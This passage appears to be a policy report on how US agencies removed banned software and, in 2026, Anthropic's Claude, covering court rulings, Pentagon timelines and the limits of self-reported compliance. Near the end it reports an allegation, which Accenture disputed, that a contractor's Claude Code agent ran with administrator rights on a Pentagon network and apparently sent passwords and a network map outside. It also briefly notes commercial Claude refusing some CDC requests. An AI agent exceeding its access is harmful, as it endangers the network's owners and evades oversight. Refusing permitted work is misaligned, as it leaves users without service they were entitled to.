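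The statutory ban of October 2018 then applied the same rule to military, intelligence and civilian systems, but no intelligence agency is publicly known to have reported what it found.

### Orion: parallel orders and a classified audit

The network command also led the Defense Department's response to the Orion attack. In April 2021 its deputy commander, Brigadier General Paul Fredenburgh, told a conference that the command had directed 44 defense organizations to disconnect, clear and patch immediately. The conference report, AFCEA's *DISA and JFHQ-DODIN's Orchestrated Response to SolarWinds* (2021), gives no date for the order but records that on the day the attack became public, Vice Admiral Nancy Norton, who then led the command, told operations staff to start looking for a breach.

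Norton's staff worked at the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs much of the department's network, including its 12 main connections to the internet. Fredenburgh said the two organizations used these connections to detect and block traffic that could have exploited the back door. They also wrote a playbook for the 44 organizations and offered them specialist teams to search for intruders. CISA had no comparable chain of command over civilian agencies and had to leave most of this work to them.

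Doubleday (2020) reported in *NSA issues new internal guidance to protect defense networks in wake* that by December 15, two days after CISA's directive, the NSA had sent its own nonpublic guidance to defense agencies and contractors. The civilian and military instructions may have differed on patches. CISA did not let civilian agencies install them until December 30, whereas Fredenburgh described the military order as including patching. He may also have been describing later steps, so this does not prove that the military patched sooner.

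According to FedScoop, the department soon announced that it had "no evidence of compromise" of its network, after several news outlets reported that intruders had breached parts of the Pentagon. *DoD Looks Into Networks for Signs of Breach Amid SolarWinds Orion Compromise* (Edwards, 2020) said that this applied to both classified and unclassified networks. Officials repeated the claim in April. But the department did not say how many copies of Orion it had or how long units took to disconnect them, so the military has no public equivalent of CISA's 72-hour figure.

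Fredenburgh also acknowledged that if a private security firm had not disclosed the attack, "we may still be sitting here today not realizing the problem". The military had therefore not detected the back door itself, which is a reason to be somewhat cautious about its early announcement that it had found no breach.

The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General announced an audit of the military's response in February 2021 (*Audit of DoD Actions Taken to Protect DoD Information Network*, 2021) and issued a classified report on September 1, 2022. The office's public listing (DoW OIG) shows one recommendation still open but omits its text, so outsiders can't tell what the auditors wanted changed.

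### TikTok: an early ban and poorly controlled phones

The military banned TikTok from government devices in January 2020, according to Gizmodo, almost three years before Congress passed the No TikTok on Government Devices Act. OMB's 2023 memorandum set the same deadline for the Defense Department as for civilian agencies, which makes TikTok the clearest case of a single rule for both.

The military's own ban did not depend on OMB's memorandum, so it would not have ended automatically when OMB withdrew the memorandum in August 2026.

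DoD OIG's *The DoD's Use of Mobile Applications* (2023), an advisory published in February 2023, reported that auditors had found unauthorized apps on official phones for dating, fantasy football and secret messaging, and two apps from a Chinese drone maker. In many cases the phones let users download apps that department policy prohibited without having to get around any controls, according to DefenseScoop's *Military personnel used banned apps on DOD issued mobile devices, IG finds* (2023).

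Defense One (2023) reported that the auditors did not publish the apps' names or the number of staff with official phones. Gizmodo estimated from the size of the redactions that there were at least hundreds of apps, and thought a reference to apps for making "short-form videos" obviously meant TikTok. That guess is reasonable, but other apps make short videos too, so the advisory does not establish that TikTok was still on military phones.

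A ban had little practical effect on a phone that could download almost anything, as with the IRS's unmanaged phones. At the Pentagon, DISA itself offered unmanaged messaging and social media apps with known security flaws, according to DoW OIG. One flaw, public since August 2020, could have let an attacker run malicious code on a phone.

Among other things, the auditors recommended better training on the use of apps, and DoD OIG lists part of that recommendation as still open. Staff continued to use apps outside the department's control after the advisory. In December 2025, DoD OIG (2025) reported on staff who used such messaging apps for official business. On the same day, it released a separate evaluation of the Secretary of Defense's reported use of one of them, Signal.

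### DeepSeek: separate orders again

In January 2025, within days of R1's release, the Navy warned its personnel not to use DeepSeek, and the Pentagon began blocking it on January 28. Congress included provisions on DeepSeek in the annual defense and intelligence authorization acts in December 2025. The civilian removal order followed in July 2026.

The FASCSA orders from the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence covered a narrower range of products than the civilian order. As a result, a civilian agency might have to remove a supplier's tool that contains DeepSeek from its systems, while a military unit could lawfully keep it.

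The January 2025 block on DeepSeek probably had little effect on classified networks, because they are closed and cannot reach DeepSeek's servers. Staff could run the model there only from a downloaded copy, and neither the Pentagon nor the intelligence agencies are known to have said whether they found any such copies. The case is therefore a weak precedent for removing Claude, which was in use on classified networks before the 2026 order.

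### Testing a report of "none found"

DoD OIG's *Audit of the DoD's Actions to Mitigate Ivanti Connect Secure* (2025) is the most detailed public audit of a military order of this kind. It covers a fifth product, Ivanti Connect Secure, which lets staff connect to a network remotely. On January 8, 2024, Ivanti privately warned some customers of two serious flaws. The network command issued its first order the next day, and CISA issued its emergency directive to civilian agencies on January 19. By February 26, the command had issued nine orders, some of which replaced earlier ones.

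The auditors reviewed five of the network's 45 areas and concluded that they had generally complied, with one exception, whose name they redacted. There, officials relied on a network scan, which can miss equipment that is switched off, unresponsive or wrongly configured. The scan did not detect the Ivanti devices, so the officials reported having none before they formally passed the orders to the staff who ran the network in question. Those staff had already heard about the orders and checked their inventory, but they found no Ivanti devices because the records listed them under Juniper, their manufacturer when the department bought them.

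The network command found the devices through its own scan of the department's network, which is stronger evidence than the self-reports CISA had for Kaspersky. But the case also shows that a unit can search in good faith and wrongly report that it has nothing. This weakens any claim, like Miller's, that rests on the department's own search.

A search could miss an AI model in the same way. A contractor may sell it under another name, or a unit may train a copy on its own data and name it after a project. The auditors recommended that orders list, as far as possible, every current, previous and alternate name of a product.

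The command then let the unit keep using the devices until it could replace them, but set conditions, including limits on when the devices could be connected. The unit left them connected longer than it had agreed. Officials in the area responsible for the unit called themselves a "middle man" and assumed that the command was monitoring the devices. The command had the data to monitor them but no process for doing so, and its director of operations said it had limited tools and staff for the job.

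Some orders were also slow to reach the people who had to act on them. The command used the names of two Ivanti products interchangeably, so officials had to ask what it meant. It sent the orders over a Secret-level network although they contained no classified information, and some units lacked ready access to it. Staff had to type in lists of hostile internet addresses by hand. The command's ten-day lead over CISA does not prove that military units finished first, and the auditors redacted the dates when each area complied.

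U.S. European Command, two parts of U.S. Special Operations Command and DISA had not kept accurate records of their classified mobile devices, according to Air Force Times' *Combatant commands mishandled classified mobile devices, audit finds* (2024). Without such records, an organization cannot show that it has removed a product from all its devices.

The Department of War has corrected some of these weaknesses. DoW OIG counted 41 recommendations on software flaws and updates in 12 public reports issued between March 2019 and May 2026, and had verified that the department had carried out 35 of them. The intelligence agencies are harder to judge because no known public audit covers how they handled any of the four products. When GAO audited Homeland Security's directives, it looked only at civilian agencies.

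## Claude in civilian agencies, 2026

The order against Claude applied to every federal agency, but it began as a contract dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department. The department's terms for using Claude ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In fall 2025 it asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet control lethal weapons reliably and that surveillance law did not anticipate what AI makes possible. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth held that no supplier should have a veto over military operations. The department also said it did not intend to conduct mass surveillance or take humans out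 of targeting decisions (Ma, *Trump orders U.S. government to stop using Anthropic*, 2026). The two sides disagreed mainly about who should set the limits. On February 24, 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. Amodei publicly refused on February 26.

### The president's post

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Trump posted on Truth Social that he was directing every federal agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE all use of Anthropic's technology". He gave "Agencies like the Department of War who are using Anthropic's products, at various levels" six months to phase it out, and threatened Anthropic with civil and criminal consequences if it did not help during that period.

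It was unclear which agencies had six months to phase out Anthropic's technology. O'Brien and Toropin (2026), in *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*, took the post to mean that the Pentagon had six months and most other agencies had to stop at once. FedScoop, in *Anthropic faces fallout across federal agencies from DOD clash*, took the phase-out to cover any agency using the technology "at various levels". On that reading, the immediate ban would have applied mainly to agencies that weren't using Claude. Most civilian agencies that took action did so as if they had no extra time.

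The post came without any of the usual legal forms of a removal order, which are a directive from Homeland Security, an order under FASCSA, or a memorandum from the White House budget office. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was designating Anthropic a supply chain risk and barring military contractors from any commercial activity with it. Neither post cited legal authority, according to PPC Land's *Judge blocks Pentagon from blacklisting Anthropic over AI safety stance*. Hegseth signed a formal designation under section 3252 on March 3, but that section covers the military's national security systems and gave him no power over civilian agencies.

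Civilian agencies therefore had only the president's instruction to act on. Government lawyers later told the court that the agencies were "merely engaged in internal IT housekeeping, choosing amongst optional AI models". An agency can stop using an optional tool without a special statute, but several agencies had announced that they were acting because the president had told them to.

Trump's post also lacked the practical details of the Kaspersky directive. He did not define "Anthropic's technology", require agencies to search for it, ask them to report when they had finished, or provide for exemptions.

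### How widely agencies used Claude

In August 2025 Anthropic and the General Services Administration (GSA) announced a deal to offer Claude to all three branches of government. Each agency paid $1 for a year of access. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) rolled Claude out to all its staff that December.

FedScoop found other uses in the agencies' AI inventories, which list the AI systems they use or are testing. Commerce Department staff used Claude to write analytical reports, draw charts and document their work. The Energy Department's Idaho National Laboratory was testing it for coding and other tasks. Anthropic was one of several suppliers for a Customs and Border Protection system for summarizing documents and generating text. The entries do not show how many people used Claude or how badly the work would suffer without it.

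Anthropic's head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy, told the court he knew of six agencies that had ended contracts or stopped using Claude since the order, and ten more that had contracts or used Claude through other companies, according to FedScoop's *District court temporarily blocks Anthropic ban, supply-chain risk designation*. The total of sixteen is close to the fourteen civilian agencies that found Kaspersky software in 2017. But Kaspersky was a marginal product in the government, whereas HHS alone had given Claude to its whole workforce.

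### The first week

The government later had to give the court its internal emails and alerts about the order. Most of the dates and steps below come from those documents.

| Agency | First known steps | Date in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GSA | Suspended Claude on USAi, its platform for testing AI models; announced its removal from the purchasing schedule | February 27 |
| Office of Personnel Management | Blocked access | February 27 |
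| HHS | Announced it would disable its enterprise Claude service | February 27 |
| State Department | Told staff to cancel everything with Anthropic, including its work as a subcontractor | About February 27 |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Refused a request to authorize Claude and prohibited its use | February 28 |
| NASA | Ended at least some access | About February 28 |
| Federal Housing Finance Agency | Announced it was ending all use | By March 2 |
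| Treasury Department | Announced it was ending all use; Claude was unavailable by the end of the week | March 2 |
| Securities and Exchange Commission | Told staff to make Claude inaccessible | Week of March 2 |
| Energy Department | Its nuclear security agency paused work that used Claude and sent Anthropic stop-work orders | Week of March 2 |
| Department of Veterans Affairs | Suspended access until further guidance | March 3 |
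| Department of Homeland Security | Ordered firewall blocks for all users | Early March |
| Commerce Department | Several offices removed Anthropic products | Early March |

Thirteen civilian agencies took some step to stop using Claude, while Ramasamy had counted six terminations. The figures measure different things, since several agencies only suspended access, and some may have acted after he made his count. Still, Anthropic sold much of its service through other companies, so it could not easily tell who had stopped using it.

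The evidence that agencies finished removing Claude is weaker than the evidence for Kaspersky's software. An email telling staff to block Claude shows only that someone gave the instruction. The Treasury is the only department for which the documents cited by the court confirm that Claude was gone from its systems. Without Anthropic's lawsuit, the public would have known little beyond what the agencies chose to announce.

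### Why access could end in hours

Agencies could act this fast because they used hosted services and did not have the weights on their own machines. Administrators only had to disable accounts or block the connection. GSA simply withdrew the Claude models from its own testing platform.

The State Department kept its chatbot but replaced the model behind it, Claude, with one from OpenAI, according to PPC Land. Staff could keep using a familiar tool, though the new model would answer some of their questions differently.

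HHS told staff it would preserve their user history. Investigators would need such records in a safety recall, as they did after the Orion attack. But the saved history and the intact service on the host's computers also made it easy to turn Claude back on.

### What took longer

An agency could close its Claude accounts without knowing which of its work depended on the model. On March 2, three days after announcing the switch-off, HHS told employees to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". The Kaspersky directive, by contrast, had required agencies to search for the software and make a plan before removing it. Cutting access first is safer if a model is dangerous, but staff then discover what they relied on it for when it stops working. The Energy Department's nuclear security agency had to pause work.

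Claude was harder to remove from suppliers' products. One Anthropic partner, which paid the company millions of dollars a year, replaced Claude with a competing model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with questions or worries about the government's actions. Trade associations for government contractors told the court that their members faced a "compliance crisis", with no clear guidance on products that contained work Claude had helped produce.

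Trump's order to stop using "Anthropic's technology" could mean only closing programmers' Claude accounts, or also replacing the code that Claude had helped write. The DeepSeek order later left contractors with the same uncertainty.

Removing Claude from GSA's schedule affected future orders but did not stop agencies from getting the model through cloud companies or contractors' tools. An agency that gets Claude this way may know little about what it is getting. In 2025, for example, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests, and Anthropic had to work with outside partners to fix the problem.

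How long complete removal would have taken is unknown, because a court order interrupted the work after 34 days.

### The March injunction and Claude's return

Anthropic sued on March 9, and on March 26 Judge Rita Lin granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that holds while a case continues. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026) barred agencies from carrying out the president's instruction or keeping any guidance based on it. It also suspended Hegseth's designation and his ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic. Lin delayed the order for seven days so that the government could ask a higher court to block it. The government appealed on April 2 but did not ask for an emergency stay, and the injunction took effect that day.

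Lin did not require anyone to use Claude. An agency could still choose another supplier for lawful reasons, so the State Department, for example, could keep its new model if it preferred that one.

Claude returned to civilian agencies about as quickly as it had left. GSA withdrew its removal announcement, put Anthropic's models back on its purchasing schedule and said it would offer them in its own chat tool. HHS staff received emails saying they could log in again and would find their earlier conversations, according to TechRadar's *'Orwellian Notion'*. Swift (2026) reported in *Federal workers can log back in to Anthropic's Claude following US injunction* that other federal workers were getting similar notices by April 6.

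That day the government also filed a report certifying that it had complied. The government said agencies had rescinded their restrictions, restored access and told contractors to reinstate Anthropic's services, according to Mayrell (2026) in *Anthropic Blacklisting Blocked, For Now*. It was again reporting on its own compliance, though a false statement to a judge carries more risk than a false entry on a department's form. The Defense Department added that it would continue moving to other suppliers, according to MLex's *US says it's in compliance with injunction blocking Anthropic risk designation* (2026).

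Some agencies soon did more than restore the old service. According to news reports that Lin cited, the White House budget office was preparing in April to let agencies use Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, and NASA was starting to deploy it. NASA had ended at least some of its access to Claude less than two months before. In June, the government and Anthropic had a separate dispute over two newer models, which ended when officials lifted their restrictions on the models, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says Trump administration lifted restrictions*.

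### Judge Lin's ruling of August 27

Lin issued her final ruling on August 27, exactly six months after the president's post, when the phase-out would have ended. She decided most of the case for Anthropic, on three main grounds.

The first was retaliation for speech. The First Amendment bars the government from punishing a company for criticizing it, even during contract talks. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance", and the Pentagon complained in its four-page justification of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Government lawyers argued that the department would have judged the risk the same if Anthropic had refused its terms in silence. Lin was not persuaded, because Anthropic had worked under the same restrictions for two years and officials had recorded no supply chain concern. Under Secretary Emil Michael, who wrote the justification, had also emailed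 Amodei the day after the designation to say they were "very close" to a deal.

Lin also found that Anthropic had been entitled to notice and a chance to reply before the government barred it from federal work. Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic presented evidence that it could do neither to a model already installed on the department's systems. The government did not challenge that evidence, and it dropped the claim. In Lin's view, the company could have corrected the mistake immediately if anyone had asked.

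Her third ground was that Hegseth had misused section 3252. She read its definition of supply chain risk to cover hidden sabotage by an adversary, and decided that openly insisting on contract terms did not qualify. Hegseth had also skipped required steps. He told Congress that milder measures would not work but did not discuss any. The rules assign the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, but it came from Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic. The government conceded that no statute supported the ban on contractors' commercial dealings. It had already said that the department would not drop contractors for using Anthropic's products in unrelated work, according to Kilpatrick Townsend's *Anthropic Granted Preliminary Injunction by Federal Court Regarding “Supply Chain Risk” Designation*.

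Little of this would prevent a recall based on real evidence that a model was dangerous. Officials acting on test results would not be punishing speech, and Lin accepted that a genuine emergency can justify acting before the company replies. But on her reading, section 3252 would not cover a model that malfunctions without sabotage. The Claude order was not that kind of recall, as the government conceded that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other AI model whose workings are opaque.

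Lin rejected Anthropic's separate claim that the president had no power to issue the order. The company had cited procurement statutes only in passing and had not shown that he clearly exceeded his authority. Her ruling therefore leaves open whether a president can take a product off every agency's systems with a social media post if his reasons are lawful.

### Which restrictions fell

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California considered each civilian agency separately under a law that forbids agencies to impose sanctions or issue orders without legal authority. It found that eight had broken the law: the Treasury, State, Energy and Homeland Security departments, GSA, the Office of Personnel Management, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Federal Housing Finance Agency. It found that five others (HHS, Commerce, Veterans Affairs, NASA and the Securities and Exchange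 Commission) had not, because the documents did not establish that they had made a final decision. HHS had announced the shutdown of a service available to its entire staff, but the court considered this an interim step. The constitutional claims succeeded against all thirteen agencies.

Anthropic had also sued four bodies, including the Social Security Administration and the Federal Reserve Board, but it conceded that none of the four had been shown to have taken part. They may not have used Claude, may have ignored the post, or may have acted without leaving evidence.

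Lin permanently barred the government from carrying out the president's and Hegseth's instructions, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*. She also canceled the section 3252 designation, the contractor ban and the actions agencies had taken to implement the president's order. Agencies may still end their contracts with Anthropic by lawful means. She refused the government's request for a seven-day delay because the government had followed the March injunction for five months without identifying any harm.

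On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel Pentagon designation made under a different statute and rejected Anthropic's constitutional arguments in that case. In October, the government's appeal against the March injunction was still pending in the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California.

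## Claude in the Pentagon and on classified networks, 2026

Civilian agencies could shut off Claude within days because they reached it over the internet. But the Defense Department was running it on closed classified networks, and analysts were using it in a war. On October 5, 2026, 220 days after Hegseth's first order, the department told the BBC that it had "ceased the use of Anthropic products".

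Civilian agencies got Claude back in April, but the Pentagon went on removing it because one of Hegseth's two designations of Anthropic as a supply chain risk was still in force. The California injunction suspended only the designation under section 3252. The other rested on section 4713, the part of FASCSA that lets an agency head act alone, and only the federal appeals court in Washington could review it. On April 8 that court refused to suspend it while the case went on, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering in how the department obtained AI during a war.

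### What the military used Claude for

In late 2024 Anthropic became the first AI company to meet the Pentagon's security requirements for classified work, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*. In March 2026 it was still the only one with models on the department's classified systems, CBS News reported in *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*.

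Many analysts used Claude through the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main platform for organizing intelligence, which the software company Palantir operates. The BBC's sources said analysts used Maven to sort satellite images, drone footage and other data, then fed the data to Claude and other language models for tasks such as identifying possible targets. Officials also used Claude to write one-page briefs for their superiors.

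Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Scientific American in March that the military used Claude more like a chatbot than an agent. It sat on top of existing software and could not fire a weapon or take any other physical action. This should have made it easier to remove than a model that operates other systems by itself.

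The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, the day after Hegseth announced the ban. A person familiar with the military's use of Claude told CBS News that its main job was to search large numbers of intelligence reports, find patterns and summarize them. Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral, said the military was processing about a thousand potential targets a day and striking most of them. He credited AI in general with the speed, so his figure does not measure Claude's share. Still, switching Claude off without a substitute would have put this kind of work at risk.

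### How the deadline moved

Hegseth's six-month deadline would have fallen on August 27. Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, reset it twice, each time starting a new 180-day count. Breaking Defense obtained her second memo, and its article *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) gives most of the dates below.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Date set for removal |
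|---|---|---|
| February 27 | Hegseth announces a six-month phase-out | August 27 |
| March 6 | Davies signs her first memo | September 2 |
| April 2 | Davies signs her second memo | September 29 |
| May 21 | The Air Force issues its own order | |
| July 9 | The Air Force Research Laboratory writes to its contractors | September 1, for those contractors |
| October 5 | The department says it has stopped using Anthropic's products | |

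By its own account, the department finished 39 days after Hegseth's original date. Davies' second memo explains 27 of those days.

The two memos were nearly identical, but in the second Davies no longer called Anthropic "an unacceptable supply chain risk". She dated it April 2, the day the California injunction took effect. She may have reissued the memo so it would not appear to rest on a designation a judge had just suspended, and the later deadline followed from the new date. This is an inference from the dates, as the Pentagon did not answer Breaking Defense's request for comment.

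The order was delayed further as it passed down the chain of command. The Air Force took 49 days after the second memo to issue its own, which was less than a page long. The laboratory's letter of July 9 came 98 days into the 180-day period. It gave contractors until August 1 to report any use of Anthropic's products and until September 1 to remove them, to leave officials time for paperwork before the department's deadline. Some contractors had evidently heard earlier, because the laboratory told those who had already replied to ignore the letter. Any contractor that first learned of the order on July 9 had 23 days to find Claude in its systems and 54 days to remove it.

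The department can move faster than this. In 2024, its network command, which normally issues urgent orders, sent its first instructions on the Ivanti flaws one day after Ivanti's warning. Hegseth and Davies treated the removal of Claude as a change of supplier, and nobody is known to have ordered an emergency shutdown.

### The terms of Davies' memo

In her March memo, Davies told commanders to remove Claude first from the systems that support the most critical missions, which CBS News listed as nuclear weapons, ballistic missile defense and cyber warfare. Claude was not necessarily part of any nuclear system, since Davies may have been telling commanders where to look first. She warned that adversaries could exploit vulnerabilities in the Pentagon's daily operations, with "potential catastrophic risks to the warfighter".

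Only Davies could exempt a unit so that it could keep using Claude after the deadline. Exemptions would be available only in "rare and extraordinary circumstances", according to *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (Alper, 2026). The unit had to show that its work was critical and directly supported national security operations, show that it had no workable alternative, and explain how it would reduce the risk.

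This test was strict as written, but in March many classified users could probably have met part of it, because no other company's model was yet running on their networks. Franklin Turner, a government contracts lawyer at McCarter & English, told Alper that he expected "a flurry of waiver requests". Davies is not known to have said how many requests she received or granted. Under the TikTok ban, agencies at least had to give the budget office a count of most of their exceptions.

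The order also covered contractors, but only for their work on defense contracts. Davies gave contracting officers 30 days to notify companies, which then had to certify by the 180-day deadline that they had fully complied.

### What had to be replaced

Replacing the model itself was the easy part. A person close to Palantir, which hosted Claude inside the military's secure networks, told Scientific American that it was "simple to swap out the models and to install new ones". The work around the model took longer:

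- Technicians had to disconnect Claude from each tool that used it, one at a time.
- Security officials had to review and approve every replacement before it could run on a classified network. Kahn called software changes at the Pentagon "excruciating" and said that even installing Microsoft Office could take many months.
- Staff had to learn how the new model behaved.

Each model makes its own mistakes, and people who had worked with Claude for months knew which of its answers to check. Kahn, who studies automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily, worried that they would keep checking for Claude's errors while the new model made different ones. The risk was greatest for the heaviest users, who had built the most elaborate routines around Claude. Officials who recall a faulty model would also have to accept some of this risk, because the replacement could introduce its own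 errors when staff are least able to notice them.

The department had no replacement ready. OpenAI announced an agreement for classified networks within hours of the ban, but this did not give analysts a working model. On March 17, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said it would take more than a month even to start moving away from the Anthropic products in use in the Iran war, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). The department later also signed contracts with Google and xAI.

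Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, later said that depending on one model had been a mistake, whatever the merits of the dispute. The State Department changed the model behind its chatbot within days. The Pentagon could have skipped the slowest step, approving a replacement for its classified networks, if it had already approved a second model.

At least one service, the Marine Corps, decided early not to use Claude in Maven. *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs* (Rozouvan and Barton, 2026) reports that Marine Colonel Arlon Smith described this plan on March 20. It is unclear whether the Marines had used Claude in Maven before.

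### The National Security Agency and Mythos

The military also used Mythos, a newer Anthropic model that is especially good at finding and fixing software flaws. The removal order covered all of Anthropic's products, but in May Michael described Mythos as "a separate national security moment" that the government as a whole was handling, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The report is based on his interviews with CNBC.

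In June, parts of the National Security Agency, which belongs to the Defense Department, lost access to a version called Mythos 5. *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* (DiMolfetta, 2026) linked the loss to the dispute over the designation. The cut did not extend to the whole department, at least not permanently. One of the BBC's sources said Pentagon employees had used Anthropic's tools, including Mythos, "throughout the whole period of the controversy".

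Officials who order the recall of an unsafe model would have to settle this question first. A maker may sell several models with different names and abilities but similar training, and the most capable may be both the most dangerous and the one agencies least want to lose.

### Conflicting accounts of completion

Four statements bear on how completely the department removed Claude, and they are hard to reconcile. Michael made the first to reporters on September 10, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026).

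| Date in 2026 | Who | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| September 10 | Michael | About 90 percent has moved; all Maven and Palantir work moved "months ago"; the rest will follow by the end of the month |
| Published October 5 | Several unnamed BBC sources | Claude was still in use the week before, including in Maven and in operations against Iran |
| October 5 | The department, in a statement to the BBC | The Pentagon has stopped using Anthropic's products |
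| November 20 | Michael, on CNBC | The Pentagon does not use Claude for war, for its supply chain or for the tasks Anthropic refuses |

Michael gave no evidence for his 90 percent figure and did not explain what it measured. He could have meant networks, contracts, users or individual tools, and the remaining 10 percent could have included some of the most important work.

The clearest contradiction is over whether Maven still used Claude. Michael said all the Palantir work had moved months before September, but several people told the BBC that Claude was still embedded in Maven at the end of that month. These sources included former officials and contractors who had worked closely with the department on AI. Some may have been describing what they had seen before then, and one had seen Palantir demonstrate Maven earlier in the year. Michael was better placed to know, but he was defending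 a policy he had helped to create.

Both accounts could be partly true. Maven can pass data to several language models, so Palantir may have made another model the default without removing Claude for everyone. Michael could then have considered the work transferred while some analysts were still using Claude. This difference would be crucial in a recall, because adding a safe model doesn't stop staff from using an unsafe one that is still available.

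Late use did not necessarily break the rules. The deadline was Tuesday, September 29, and the BBC's sources were describing that week. A unit could lawfully have used Claude until the deadline, or longer if Davies had granted it an exemption.

The department issued its October 5 statement only after the BBC asked about reports that Claude was still widely used. An official confirmed that use had stopped but is not known to have described any inspection, such as a search of classified servers for copies of the model. The department may also have stopped using Claude without removing it, and no official is known to have said what happened to the copies on the classified networks.

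Michael added to the doubt in November, when CNBC asked him whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all. "Not for sort of war activities," he replied, and he also ruled out supply chain activities and "those things that they refuse to do". His answer left open whether other uses continued. He may have been speaking loosely on live television, or allowing for Mythos, unclassified research or work under an exemption.

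A department that removes every copy it bought may still have to deal with copies or accounts it did not buy. In October, WIRED reported that a contractor from the consulting firm Accenture had connected a personal account for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to a system on the Pentagon's unclassified network, which connects to the internet. According to IBTimes UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System* (2026), the agent ran there for about two months with administrator's rights and apparently sent passwords and a map of the network to an outside website. Accenture said an independent investigation had found the allegations to be without merit. It is unclear from the published account whether this happened before or after the ban, so it is not evidence that anyone violated the order. If the account is accurate, an agent with wide powers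 went unnoticed for weeks on a network that the department monitors, and a list of purchased licenses would not have revealed it.

### What contractors had to certify

The department relied on companies to report their own use of Claude. Air Force laboratory contractors did so through an online form. The laboratory asked them to find anything "provided by" Anthropic or its affiliates anywhere in their systems, a much larger task than closing employees' accounts. Turner told Alper that companies might also struggle to confirm that their software contained no open-source code from Anthropic.

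As with Kaspersky, the accuracy of each answer was limited by the company's knowledge of its suppliers. The department had one advantage over Homeland Security in 2017, because it required every contractor, including those that found nothing, to certify compliance, at least under the March memo. But no figures are known for how many companies certified or how many found Claude, and it is not known whether anyone checked their answers.

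It was also unclear what contractors were legally required to do. The FASCSA clause in federal contracts tells companies to check SAM.gov for exclusion orders. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the department needed to post an order there to apply the exclusion broadly, but it had still not posted one against Anthropic by mid-October, more than seven months after Hegseth signed the designation.

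Steptoe's lawyers also noted that the department had suggested it could keep Anthropic's products off certain company systems even when the company was not using them for a defense contract. They thought this might exceed the department's powers under FASCSA. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) was more cautious. It advised contractors with FASCSA clauses that they might have to identify and report any Anthropic product they used for government work, and stop using it if the department told them to. The firm thought it would depend on the case whether these duties also covered administrative functions outside that work.

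Contractors also had a commercial reason to wait. If Anthropic won in court, a judge could require the department and its suppliers to undo the work they had just done.

### Why removal took seven months

Kahn thought the delay showed that AI models are "not just plug and play" once an organization has built them into its systems, so the department could not remove Claude sooner. A former senior defense official instead attributed the delay to reluctance among some staff, telling the BBC that there had been "concern with moving beyond Anthropic to OpenAI" and other tools.

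The evidence favors the technical explanation for the delay in the spring. No other company's model was running on the classified networks in March, and Stanley said publicly that he needed more than a month just to begin. Security approval is slow for any software. But the person close to Palantir said the models themselves were easy to swap, and Michael said the Maven work had moved "months ago". If he was right, the hardest technical job was over by the summer, and something else delayed the rest.

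Reluctance is harder to document, since few officials would admit to delaying an order from the secretary. The war gave them a reason to delay, because any interruption could have affected ongoing operations, and the BBC's sources regarded Claude as a critical tool. Davies also recognized in the exemption rule that some units might be unable to give it up. But Michael said Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but if many users agreed with him, they had little reason to resist the order.

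One official told Vincent that Claude at home could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. The official attributed the difference mainly to features missing from GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's unclassified AI platform, rather than to Claude itself. Staff could not build agents on the platform or connect the model to their email.

The injunction probably also slowed Claude's removal. In April the administration was letting government employees and contractors keep using Claude while it complied with Judge Lin's order, according to *No, the D.C. Circuit Did Not Give Trump a Victory over Anthropic*, a National Review opinion article critical of the ban. The Pentagon had told Lin's court that it would keep moving to other suppliers, but a unit that could lawfully keep Claude until late September had no need to hurry.

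Most likely, the lack of an approved substitute determined the pace at first, and the generous deadline mattered more later. The 220 days therefore measure how long an orderly replacement took during a war, with lawsuits pending, not how fast the department could have cut off Claude. Palantir could perhaps have done that in hours if the department had been willing to lose the work Claude was doing.

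Officials also behaved as if the danger were not urgent, since they kept using Claude to help choose targets while calling it an unacceptable risk. If they had discovered a real fault in the model, such as a tendency to misidentify civilian buildings, seven months of continued use could have killed many people.

### The appeals court ruling of September 25

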